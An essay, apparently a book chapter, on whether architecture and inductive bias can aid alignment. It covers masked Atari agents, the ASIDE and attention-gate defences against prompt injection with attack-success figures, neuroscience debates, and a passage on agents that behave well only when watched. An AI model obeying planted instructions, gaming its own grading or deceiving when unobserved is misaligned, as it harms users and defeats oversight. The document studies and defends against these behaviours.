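Delfosse and colleagues mention that an extra reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball also stopped agents from relying on the opponent, as deleting it had. In Kangaroo, another game, the reward was at fault because agents earned more by punching monkeys than by climbing to rescue the young kangaroo, which is the goal of the game. They needed an additional reward for climbing, and the bottleneck helped mainly by making that reward easy to write.

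### Masks that leave the opponent visible

In a later paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues question whether a list of objects is needed. They gave an ordinary CNN the game image with everything except the objects blacked out. The opponent remained visible, and nobody told the agent which object to use. They trained agents on ordinary Pong with several types of input, then tested them with a hidden opponent or one that stopped moving after each return.

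| Input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels | 21.0 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects only, with their appearance | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Objects only, as plain white boxes | 21.0 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

All these agents won every point in training, but they had evidently learned different things. The agents given a list of properties did worst, even though the list describes the game in the terms people would use. Blüml and colleagues suggest that a CNN favours objects that are close together in the image, and the ball touches the agent's paddle while the opponent's paddle stays on the far side of the screen. A list doesn't place the ball any closer to the agent's paddle than the opponent's paddle.

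This explains the list's poor results better than the masks' good ones, because the pixel agent used the same kind of CNN and Pong has little background to remove. Each input had only three training runs, and scores for the white boxes varied widely. Still, the experiment shows that changing the input format can reverse a preference without deleting either feature.

Masking can also remove useful information. In River Raid, the player flies a plane along a river. With the river blacked out, agents scored as well as those that could see it, apparently because they had memorised its course. When the researchers changed the course, the agents with masks scored between 2,700 and 2,950, compared with about 6,700 for the pixel agent.

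Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested a wider range of agents on changes that should make games easier or leave them about as hard, such as stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game. About 130 people tried 15 of the changed games, and their scores rose in 13. Most agents got much worse. The agents with concept bottlenecks lost the least, about 20% overall, and colour changes hardly affected them, but they still did badly after most changes to how a game worked. An agent that receives only relevant objects can still learn a rule that depends on how those objects happened to move in training.

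### Ten patches out of 529

Instead of having a person choose what to remove, training can make the choice. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built an agent that bases each action on ten small patches of the image. It shrinks the image to 96 × 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7. An attention layer then lets every patch divide one vote among all the patches. With three patches, the votes might look like this:

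| | For patch A | For patch B | For patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From patch A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| From patch B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| From patch C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Patch B wins. The real agent selects the ten patches with the most votes and passes only their positions to the controller, a small recurrent network that picks the action. The controller therefore receives 20 numbers per image. It can't respond to a patch's colour or content, although these affect which patches win.

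A small change in the weights usually leaves the top ten the same, so gradient descent gets little information about how to adjust the weights. Tang and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search, which tries many variants of the weights and moves towards those that score best. They trained the agent on a car-racing game and then changed the game's appearance.

| Average score | Original | Road and grass colours shifted | Black bars at the sides | Red blob added |
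|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention bottleneck | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| Standard pixel agent | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| Agent with a learned summary of the image | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |

The bottleneck clearly helped here, but Tang and colleagues point out that the changes suited their method. The agent failed under other changes. When they added a second lane next to the road, the agent crossed to it and drove there. When they replaced the grass with a video, the car stopped while the agent's attention was on a cat in the video.

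They also trained new agents with random noise in place of the grass. These agents selected only patches of noise and never the road. Agents that could pass on 5, 10 and 20 patches scored 452, 577 and 660, so a tighter bottleneck lowered the score. The architecture limits how many patches get through, but which ones get through depends on training. A patch can be selected because it resembles something useful, as the false lane resembled a road.

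### Instructions and data in the same tokens

Language models face a similar problem when a document contains text that looks like an instruction. For example, someone might ask an email assistant to summarise a message that contains an instruction to do something else. The assistant should treat that instruction as data, meaning text to process but not obey. Getting a model to obey it is called prompt injection.

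Individual words are a poor guide to whether text is an instruction or a user's message. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared published system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give to models, with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the tokenizer, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also appeared in the messages. A token gets the same embedding in both places, so an ordinary model has to infer its role from the surrounding text.

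Developers usually put special tokens around each part of the prompt or explain in words which part is which. The model still has to pass that information from the markers to all the other tokens. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the architecture so that every token carries its role from the start.

### Rotating an embedding by 90 degrees

ASIDE needs a label for each piece of text. In an email program, the software can label the user's request as an instruction and all the emails as data. The tokenizer and the table of embeddings work as usual. Before the first layer, however, the model takes the numbers in each data token's embedding two at a time and rotates every pair by 90 degrees:

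(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

Instructions keep their ordinary embeddings. If embeddings had only two numbers, two words might look like this:

| | In an instruction | In data |
|---|---|---|
| "translate" | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| "invoice" | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) |

The two versions of "translate" are at right angles to each other, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. But the words keep the same relation to one another within each column. Multiplying the numbers of "translate" and "invoice" pairwise and adding the results gives 8 in both columns (6 + 2 on the left, 2 + 6 on the right). The rotation therefore preserves the similarities between words learned in pretraining, and it adds no weights.

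With only two numbers per embedding, another word's ordinary embedding might happen to be (−1, 3), and the network could not distinguish it from a rotated "translate". Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, so this coincidence is very unlikely.

Zverev and colleagues trained versions of one model with the angle set to eight values from 22.5 to 180 degrees, and the 90-degree version separated instructions from data best.

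But the rotation doesn't indicate which kind of text the model should obey. A designer could rotate the instructions instead of the data, and training could teach the model the same behaviour. Fine-tuning has to teach the model which text to obey and adapt the later layers to rotated embeddings, which never occurred in pretraining.

### Separation scores

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary tasks. Each task had an instruction, some input and a good response, and none contained an attack. For comparison, they fine-tuned the normal architecture in the same way, with special tokens and a written explanation to mark the instruction and the input. The normal models therefore had the same information about roles, but in a form that was harder to use.

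They also tested an earlier design called ISE (Instructional Segment Embedding), which adds the same learned list of numbers to the embedding of every data token. If that list were (0.5, −0.2), "translate" would change from (3, 1) to (3.5, 0.8).

To measure separation, the researchers inserted an unrelated request either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores high if it carries out the request when it is among the instructions but not when it is in the data. ASIDE scored between 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 points (Mistral 7B) higher than the normal models. ISE gave no consistent improvement. With Qwen3 8B, the normal model scored 45.3%, ISE 34.7% and ASIDE 71.4%.

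The Mistral model with ASIDE, which had the largest gain, also carried out far fewer of the requests it should have followed, 25.3% compared with 45.0% for the normal model. Zverev and colleagues attribute this to an unreliable measure, because the model did slightly better than the normal one on a separate test of helpfulness. The other models showed a small drop or none.

### Success of planted instructions

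The next table shows how often, on average, the six models followed instructions planted in text. BIPIA and StruQ are benchmarks, each with two versions. The ISE averages are calculated from the results for individual models.

| Benchmark | Normal (%) | ISE (%) | ASIDE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7 | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, computer code | 15.3 | 14.6 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, in-domain | 45.6 | 46.2 | 28.1 |
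| StruQ, out-of-domain | 45.0 | 50.8 | 36.0 |

The improvement on BIPIA's text tasks is convincing because the rate fell in all six models. The drop from 45% to 36% on the last benchmark is less convincing because nearly all of it comes from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other four models averaged 50.2% with the normal architecture and 49.4% with ASIDE. Results for the normal version of Qwen3 also varied widely between runs.

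ASIDE helped less when the user tried to get around the system's rules. The attack success rate fell by 8.6, 9.4 and 2.7 points on three benchmarks of this kind and didn't change on a fourth. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) notes that ISE did better than ASIDE on such tests with Qwen3. It also recommends comparing each method with its own baseline, because Zverev and colleagues started from models without earlier instruction training.

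### What the mark changes inside the network

To see why ASIDE worked better than ISE, Zverev and colleagues trained linear decoders to tell instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the test prompts had another instruction in place of the data, so a decoder couldn't rely on the wording. In the normal model, the distinction became clear only after several layers. With ASIDE and ISE, the decoders were 100% accurate from the start. In later layers, ISE's accuracy dropped to about the normal model's level, while ASIDE's stayed the highest.

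ISE's mark thus seems to fade before the model can make full use of it. It is less clear why a rotation lasts longer than an added offset. Both are easy to detect in the first layer, so being detectable there is evidently not enough to make a mark last.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the mark. In a fine-tuned ASIDE model, they gave the planted requests ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, without changing the text. The model then carried out almost twice as many of the requests, so the mark had become salient.

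Unlike the deletion in Pong, ASIDE creates no hard limit. The model still receives the whole email, because it needs the content to write a summary. The rotation makes each token's role easy to detect, and after fine-tuning the model tends to act on that role. On one benchmark, it failed to do so in 36% of cases.

### Later tests with tools

The original experiments used a single request and response, but agents work in many steps and call tools, such as programs that read files or send messages. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, a newer open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. Three of the researchers had also worked on ASIDE. The team tried eight versions, which differed in training data, training method and which text they rotated.

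| gpt-oss-20b | Planted requests followed (%) | Agent tasks solved, no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.3 | 63.2 |
| Light fine-tuning, no rotation | 80.0 | 64.2 |
| Light fine-tuning with rotation | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| Full fine-tuning with rotation (best version) | 8.7 | 9.5 |

ASIDE again greatly reduced the success of planted requests, but the model became almost useless as an agent. The best version solved 9 of 95 tasks. Typically it output text saying it was fetching a file but didn't call the tool.

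Light fine-tuning without rotation left the ability to use tools intact (second row), which suggests that the fine-tuning data alone did not cause the failures. Rotated text in the input can't have directly caused most of them either, because in 79 of the 95 tasks the best version never received any tool output to rotate. The damage must have been in the weights. Perhaps learning to process rotated text requires larger changes to the weights than ordinary fine-tuning does, and the training data had no examples of tool use to preserve that skill. If so, adding such examples might prevent the problem, but none of the eight versions was trained that way.

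Another outside test also found a drawback. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) proposes a defence that changes only the tokenizer and tests it on the published ISE and ASIDE models. Their separation training was so effective that the new defence added nothing, but that training had lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 11.4 points.

### Attention gates for trusted and untrusted text

Shilov and colleagues propose a gentler change. They leave the embeddings and all the original weights alone and add gates to the attention heads. As in gated attention, each gate lies between 0 and 1, but here it depends on the roles of the two tokens involved:

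weightᵢⱼ = gateᵢⱼ × exp(scoreᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₘ (gateᵢₘ × exp(scoreᵢₘ))

Suppose a head gives equal scores to a token in the user's request and one in an email. Without gates, each gets half the attention. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the shares are 1 ÷ 1.1 = 91% and 0.1 ÷ 1.1 = 9%. Training sets each head's gates separately, so some heads can still process the email while others give it little weight.

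If all tokens have the same role, the gates cancel out and the network computes exactly what it did before. Training adjusts only the gate values, and Llama 3.3 70B needs just 46,080 of them. The training examples contain planted instructions, paired with a response that ignores them and one that obeys them, whereas Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned on data without attacks.

On AgentDojo, the set of 95 agent tasks, the gates reduced the success rate of planted instructions against Llama from 23.1% to 0.9%. Llama also solved slightly more tasks when there was no attack. On a second set of agent tasks, AgentDyn, the gates reduced that rate from 18.5% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks solved without an attack also fell, from 33.7% to 18.3%.

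The gates held up fairly well against attackers that adapted to them. The most successful got through in 10% of cases on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 97% against the unmodified model. But attackers with full access to the weights could succeed half the time if they used about three times as much computation. A gate never reaches exactly zero, and the heads that keep processing untrusted text can pass its content on, so the gating is also a default preference.

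An architecture that makes a model less likely to obey planted instructions can also make it less likely to warn the user about them. When asked to summarise emails and flag suspicious instructions, the unmodified gpt-oss-20b flagged 11.0% of them, while the version with gates flagged 3.1%. Some heads had learned to pay more attention to untrusted text, and when only their gates were switched on, the rate rose to 28.2%.

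### Who assigns the roles

ASIDE, ISE and the attention gates all depend on labels from outside the model. An email program can supply these labels reliably because it tracks which text came from the user and which came from a sender. An attacker can't change a label through what they write in an email.

Roles are harder to assign when a user pastes a letter into a chat and types a question below it, because the software receives a single block of text that has two roles. Zverev and colleagues leave inferring roles and handling conversations of several turns for future work.

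Sometimes the same text should be treated as both data and instruction. If a user asks an agent to install a program, the agent may have to follow the program's external documentation. Labelling the documentation as data makes the agent less likely to follow it, while labelling it as an instruction gives its author the same authority as the user. Shilov and colleagues therefore recommend strict separation only for text that the model should merely process, and leave other parts of the system to decide what the user has authorised.

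## Arguments for and against aligning systems through architecture

Deleting the opponent fixed a failure in Pong, and ASIDE made several language models less likely to obey planted instructions. Researchers disagree about whether changes like these could help align much more general systems, and some of their arguments come from neuroscience. Safety researchers also debate architecture as a way to keep a model's reasoning readable to people, which is a separate question from what the model finds salient.

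### Leaving a feature out

The simplest argument for architecture is that a flawed reward can't make a network use a feature it never receives, which is a firmer guarantee than most other machine learning methods offer. If a reward favoured different actions for a red and a green apple of equal brightness, the greyscale fruit sorter could only learn a compromise between the two actions. Developers therefore don't have to foresee every mistake in the reward, as long as they know which feature to remove.

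The guarantee covers only the feature itself, though, and other features can stand in for it. For example, a bank could remove ethnicity from the input of a lending model, but the model could still infer it from applicants' neighbourhoods and first names. If applicants are split equally between two groups, and each clue indicates the right group 90% of the time with independent errors, the two clues agree for 82% of applicants and are right for 98.8% of those (0.81 ÷ 0.82). A reward that favoured discrimination could therefore produce much the same behaviour as it did before ethnicity was removed.

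Removing features is even harder in a general assistant, because people can express almost anything in several ways. The assistant also needs nearly every feature, including those that enable misuse. For example, it must recognise a lethal dose to warn a nurse about one, and recognise lies to help with a fraudulent email. When Shilov and colleagues' attention gates made a model give less weight to untrusted text, the model also flagged fewer of the suspicious instructions in that text.

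Exclusion suits narrow systems better. The designer of a fruit sorter can list what the machine needs and crop the supermarket shelf out of its images. Developers could also apply exclusion to single parts of a larger system, such as by withholding students' names from a component that marks essays. But even in a simple video game, blacking out the river hid information the agents needed once the river changed course.

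### Perception and wishful thinking

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives a different reason for limiting what reward can change. In *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, he argues that brains should not use reinforcement learning to train the areas that process sensory input. If ocean views are rewarding and reward trains perception, the brain will drift towards seeing ocean views everywhere. Byrnes later suggested a school report as a better example. Straight A's feel rewarding, but the brainstem can't read English, so the reward depends on how the learned part of the brain interprets the page.

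Suppose a fifth of all school reports contain straight A's, and a system misreads a fraction q of the rest as straight A's too. If the system earns 1 point whenever it perceives straight A's, its average reward is 0.2 + 0.8q. If someone else checks the report and gives the system 1 point for describing the grades correctly, its average reward is 0.2 + 0.8(1 − q).

| Other reports misread as straight A's | Reward for perceiving straight A's | Reward for a correct description |
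|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Half | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Byrnes's solution is to train perception by prediction and apply reward only to the part that chooses thoughts and actions. In an artificial network, a designer could do this by stopping reward updates before they reach the layers that process the input.

One commenter objected that DeepMind's Atari agents did well even though the game score trained every layer, including the first. Byrnes replied that the score comes from the game, so an agent can't raise it by misperceiving the screen. If an agent misperceives the screen and falls into a snake pit, it starts again with better weights, which an animal can't do. Another commenter pointed out that experts learn to see differently as they practise. Byrnes thinks reward causes this indirectly, by steering attention towards useful parts of a scene, where predictive learning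 then works faster.

Byrnes has since limited the claim to low-level sensory processing, partly because the basal ganglia, which are central to reinforcement learning in the brain, send signals to at least one higher visual area. According to a note on the post, readers should not assume that he still endorses all of it.

Tests or a separate grader usually supply a language model's reward, so language models are closer to the Atari agent. The argument applies more directly when a model grades itself. In Zhong's experiment, for example, one model got high ratings by saying that its answer deserved full marks.

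Even when perception is separated from reward, the part of the system that chooses actions can still seek out inputs that mislead perception. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) describes crying on demand, which many people can do, as tricking the brain's own predictors.

### The salt-deprived rats

Brains also seem to have built-in circuits that steer what an animal learns to want. Byrnes's main example is an experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They placed 12 rats in a chamber where a lever sometimes emerged from the wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever.

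After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They did not become more interested in the other two levers. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats lost much of their interest in the salt lever, although they had not tasted the very salty water again.

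The rats were tested the day after the injection. They responded to the lever instantly, whereas Byrnes writes that they changed almost instantly upon injection. Pressing the lever did nothing, so the rats were attracted to a signal for salt and weren't working to obtain it. Later tests confirmed that they now wanted salt itself. They reacted to the very salty water as they would to something pleasant, and overnight they drank 20.7 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.7 ml normally.

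The rats could not have learned this attraction from past rewards, because the very salty water had always been unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula that, apart from a term for later rewards, amounts to

current value = learned value + log κ

where κ depends on the state of the body. Normally κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and only the learned value counts. If the learned value is −2 and κ rises to 100, the current value becomes −2 + 4.6 = 2.6. But κ can't be a general increase in motivation, since the lever that signalled nothing remained unattractive.

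Byrnes attributes the effect to an innate circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that implements a rule like "if the body lacks salt and salt is about to arrive, that is good". The learned part of the brain only has to predict the taste. Evolution could therefore fix the rule in advance, even though no rat's ancestors had encountered a metal lever that predicts salt. If AI developers could do the same, they could build in a response and let the system learn which situations should trigger it.

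### Where the built-in circuits fail

Other experiments suggest that such circuits have limited influence. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they did not favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that in some earlier tests, rats had also failed to infer the higher value of salt.

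Byrnes suspects that the delay matters. The salty water arrived as soon as its lever retracted, but the thirsty rats would have had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. If the expectation of a taste fades over a few steps, it is too weak to activate the innate circuit when a rat is deciding whether to press the lever. Another result supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when full, but rarely went on to open the flap.

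An innate circuit can also motivate an animal without guiding it to the right action. Dickinson and a colleague put salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. A lever opened the salt-water door for some rats and the plain-water door for others, and the remaining door opened by itself from time to time. When the rats later lacked sodium, both groups pressed the lever, which had been disconnected, equally often. Byrnes's explanation is that the cage itself made them expect salt, which motivated them to do whatever action came to mind.

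Robinson and Berridge's result also may not have required an innate rule about salt. Byrnes concedes that the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food, and generalised from that, though he thinks this is less likely. His account has also changed, and he now says his earlier post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, has "lots of mistakes and confusions".

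But the basic effect also occurs without levers. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, Stouffer and White found that sodium-deprived rats preferred a compartment where they had drunk salt solution, while other rats preferred one where they had drunk water. The preferences reversed when the researchers swapped the groups' sodium levels.

Even if Byrnes is right, these circuits are an argument for building better reward machinery into a system, not for restricting the features it can use. Adam Marblestone, in the magazine *Asterisk*, divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks neuroscience is most useful for understanding training signals. He cites a study of the mouse brain which found that a disproportionate number of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes locates the innate circuits.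 On this view, much of what evolution built is a complicated reward function, and the cortex is left to learn. Marblestone also accepts that Byrnes's model may be of little use to AI safety if today's kind of language model turns out to be enough for general intelligence.

### Concepts that don't exist before training

Salt is an easy target for an innate circuit because taste signals enter the brain along fixed pathways. Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that innate circuits can't target concepts such as death or cheating in the same way. If the cortex starts with random connections, nobody can predict which neurons will come to represent death, so the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes people afraid. It could specify a detector for cute faces, because that detector can connect directly to cells in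 the retina.

Turner supports this with the case of people born blind, whose brains organise themselves very differently. If concern for others depended on a circuit that detected the concept of a person at one fixed location in the brain, people born blind should lack that concern, but they don't.

AI designers have the same problem. Before training, a designer who wants a system to value trees can't write a program that will read from the system's activity how many trees it believes there are. The designer can mark which tokens come from an email, as ASIDE does, because that information is available outside the network, but there is no such label for whether the model is being honest.

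A reviewer of Turner's post replied that the genome doesn't need to encode where a concept will form. Older circuits already respond to signals from the body, and the cortex learns to predict those signals, so its concepts become linked to the older circuits. For example, the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off an ancient fear response. Byrnes similarly proposes hundreds of learned predictors, each of which forecasts one innate reaction, such as goosebumps or crying.

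Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this mechanism but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts. Turner's estimate of the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events rose from 4% to 8% and later fell to 3%.

*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise the broader theory that Turner helped develop. But values could be heritable without a dedicated circuit for each one, because genes might affect how quickly a brain region learns or how strongly it responds to reward.

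The reviewer's mechanism is promising for AI, but the attachment it describes forms during training. A developer could build in a fixed response to predicted harm, but examples would still determine what the system counts as harm. Developers can also use labelled examples and a decoder to search for a concept after pretraining. By then, the training text has shaped the concept, and the decoder may find information that the network doesn't use.

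### The Bitter Lesson

Building designers' knowledge into a system may also limit it in the long run. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually win. In chess, a program based on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. Speech recognition and computer vision also moved from hand-built knowledge to learning from data. Sutton advises researchers to build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture" the world's arbitrary complexity.

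Sutton's essay is about performance, but its conclusion matters for alignment too. If a built-in safeguard makes a system less capable, and the gap widens as computing power grows, developers will be tempted to remove it. Vision transformers illustrate the trend. They dropped convolution's assumption that neighbouring pixels matter most, and Nottingham's *The bitter lesson six years on* recounts that they achieved the best results in image recognition once they could train on more than 300 million images.

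The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed with Sutton within a week. He argued that convolutional networks succeeded because people had designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the frame, and that a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. Sutton had mentioned in his essay that modern vision networks kept convolution and certain invariances. Vision transformers later showed that large datasets can make up for much of what convolution provides. Brooks's example is therefore weaker than it was in 2019, though his point about computation still holds where data are scarce.

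Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of Sutton's bitter lesson. The "soft" reading is that methods built on human knowledge have historically lost to methods built on computation, and the "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers argues that language models owe their success to the scale of human data and not just to computation. This weakens the case against using human knowledge but gives little support to aligning systems through architecture, because the knowledge enters through the training text.

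Sutton's examples also come from contests where performance was the only goal. People accept some loss of performance to make other machines safer, so the size of the loss matters. For language models acting as agents, the loss from attention gates and ASIDE ranges from none to almost all of their usefulness. The tests did not show whether this loss grows with scale, as Sutton's argument implies it would.

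### Does low-level bias say anything about deception?

The biases that researchers can measure in an untrained network mostly concern frequency, position and locality, rather than the honesty and intent that alignment is about. In a roundup of papers on inductive bias, Quintin Pope explains that an untrained network's neural tangent kernel gives a list of functions and how easily the network can learn each one. Researchers can rank these functions by frequency, but not easily by "how much learning them inclines the network towards liking geese". Ranking them by how much they incline the network towards deception or a desire for power is also hard.

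A preference for low sensitivity, the measure used for transformers, would make an agent that behaves well only when watched far easier to learn than some truthful models. Suppose the first bit of a 100-bit input indicates whether anyone is watching. Flipping that bit changes the agent's behaviour and flipping any other does not, so its sensitivity is 1. An agent that always behaves well has a sensitivity of 0, so the measure rates it as only slightly simpler. A model that truthfully reports whether the input has an even number of ones has a sensitivity of 100, because flipping any bit changes its answer.

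Some researchers also doubt that similarities between brains and neural networks are reassuring. Both need a preference for simple rules to generalise at all, so they could share 99% of their inductive biases and still end up with very different values.

However, inductive bias must matter to deception in some way, because an honest model and one that deceives only when unobserved can give identical answers throughout training. This is the same kind of tie as the one between colour and shape. It is unclear whether anyone can usefully measure what breaks it.

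Pope is fairly hopeful about this. A network's kernel changes during training to fit the labels, so the kernel of a pretrained language model may favour meaningful behaviours and not just smooth functions. Researchers could then estimate how easily the model would learn to deceive at several points in training. A rough estimate might be enough, since researchers can use kernels to rank tasks by how easy they are to learn, even when the kernels predict a network's overall performance badly.

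With the fruit sorter's kernel, researchers could compare labels that follow colour with labels that follow shape. To make a similar comparison for a language model, they would need a set of honest answers and a set of deceptive ones. The sets would have to include situations in which honest and deceptive answers differ, so the researchers would already need a good idea of when the model might deceive. They would also have to distinguish lies from honest mistakes, which can use exactly the same words.

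Pope had found no attempt to measure the biases of a trained language model this way and expected that doing so would be very difficult. Some effects also appear only over many training steps, so measuring the kernel at one point in training would miss them.

The fine-tuning experiments with harmful medical advice suggest that broad tendencies can be easier to learn than narrow ones, but the experiments can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of pretraining.

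Pope expects many important biases to come from complex interactions between architecture, training method and data. For example, people tend to identify animals by shape but liquids by texture. Pope thinks a bias that depends on learned categories like these is nearly impossible to build into an architecture. Honesty probably depends on learned categories too, including what another person believes and what would mislead them.
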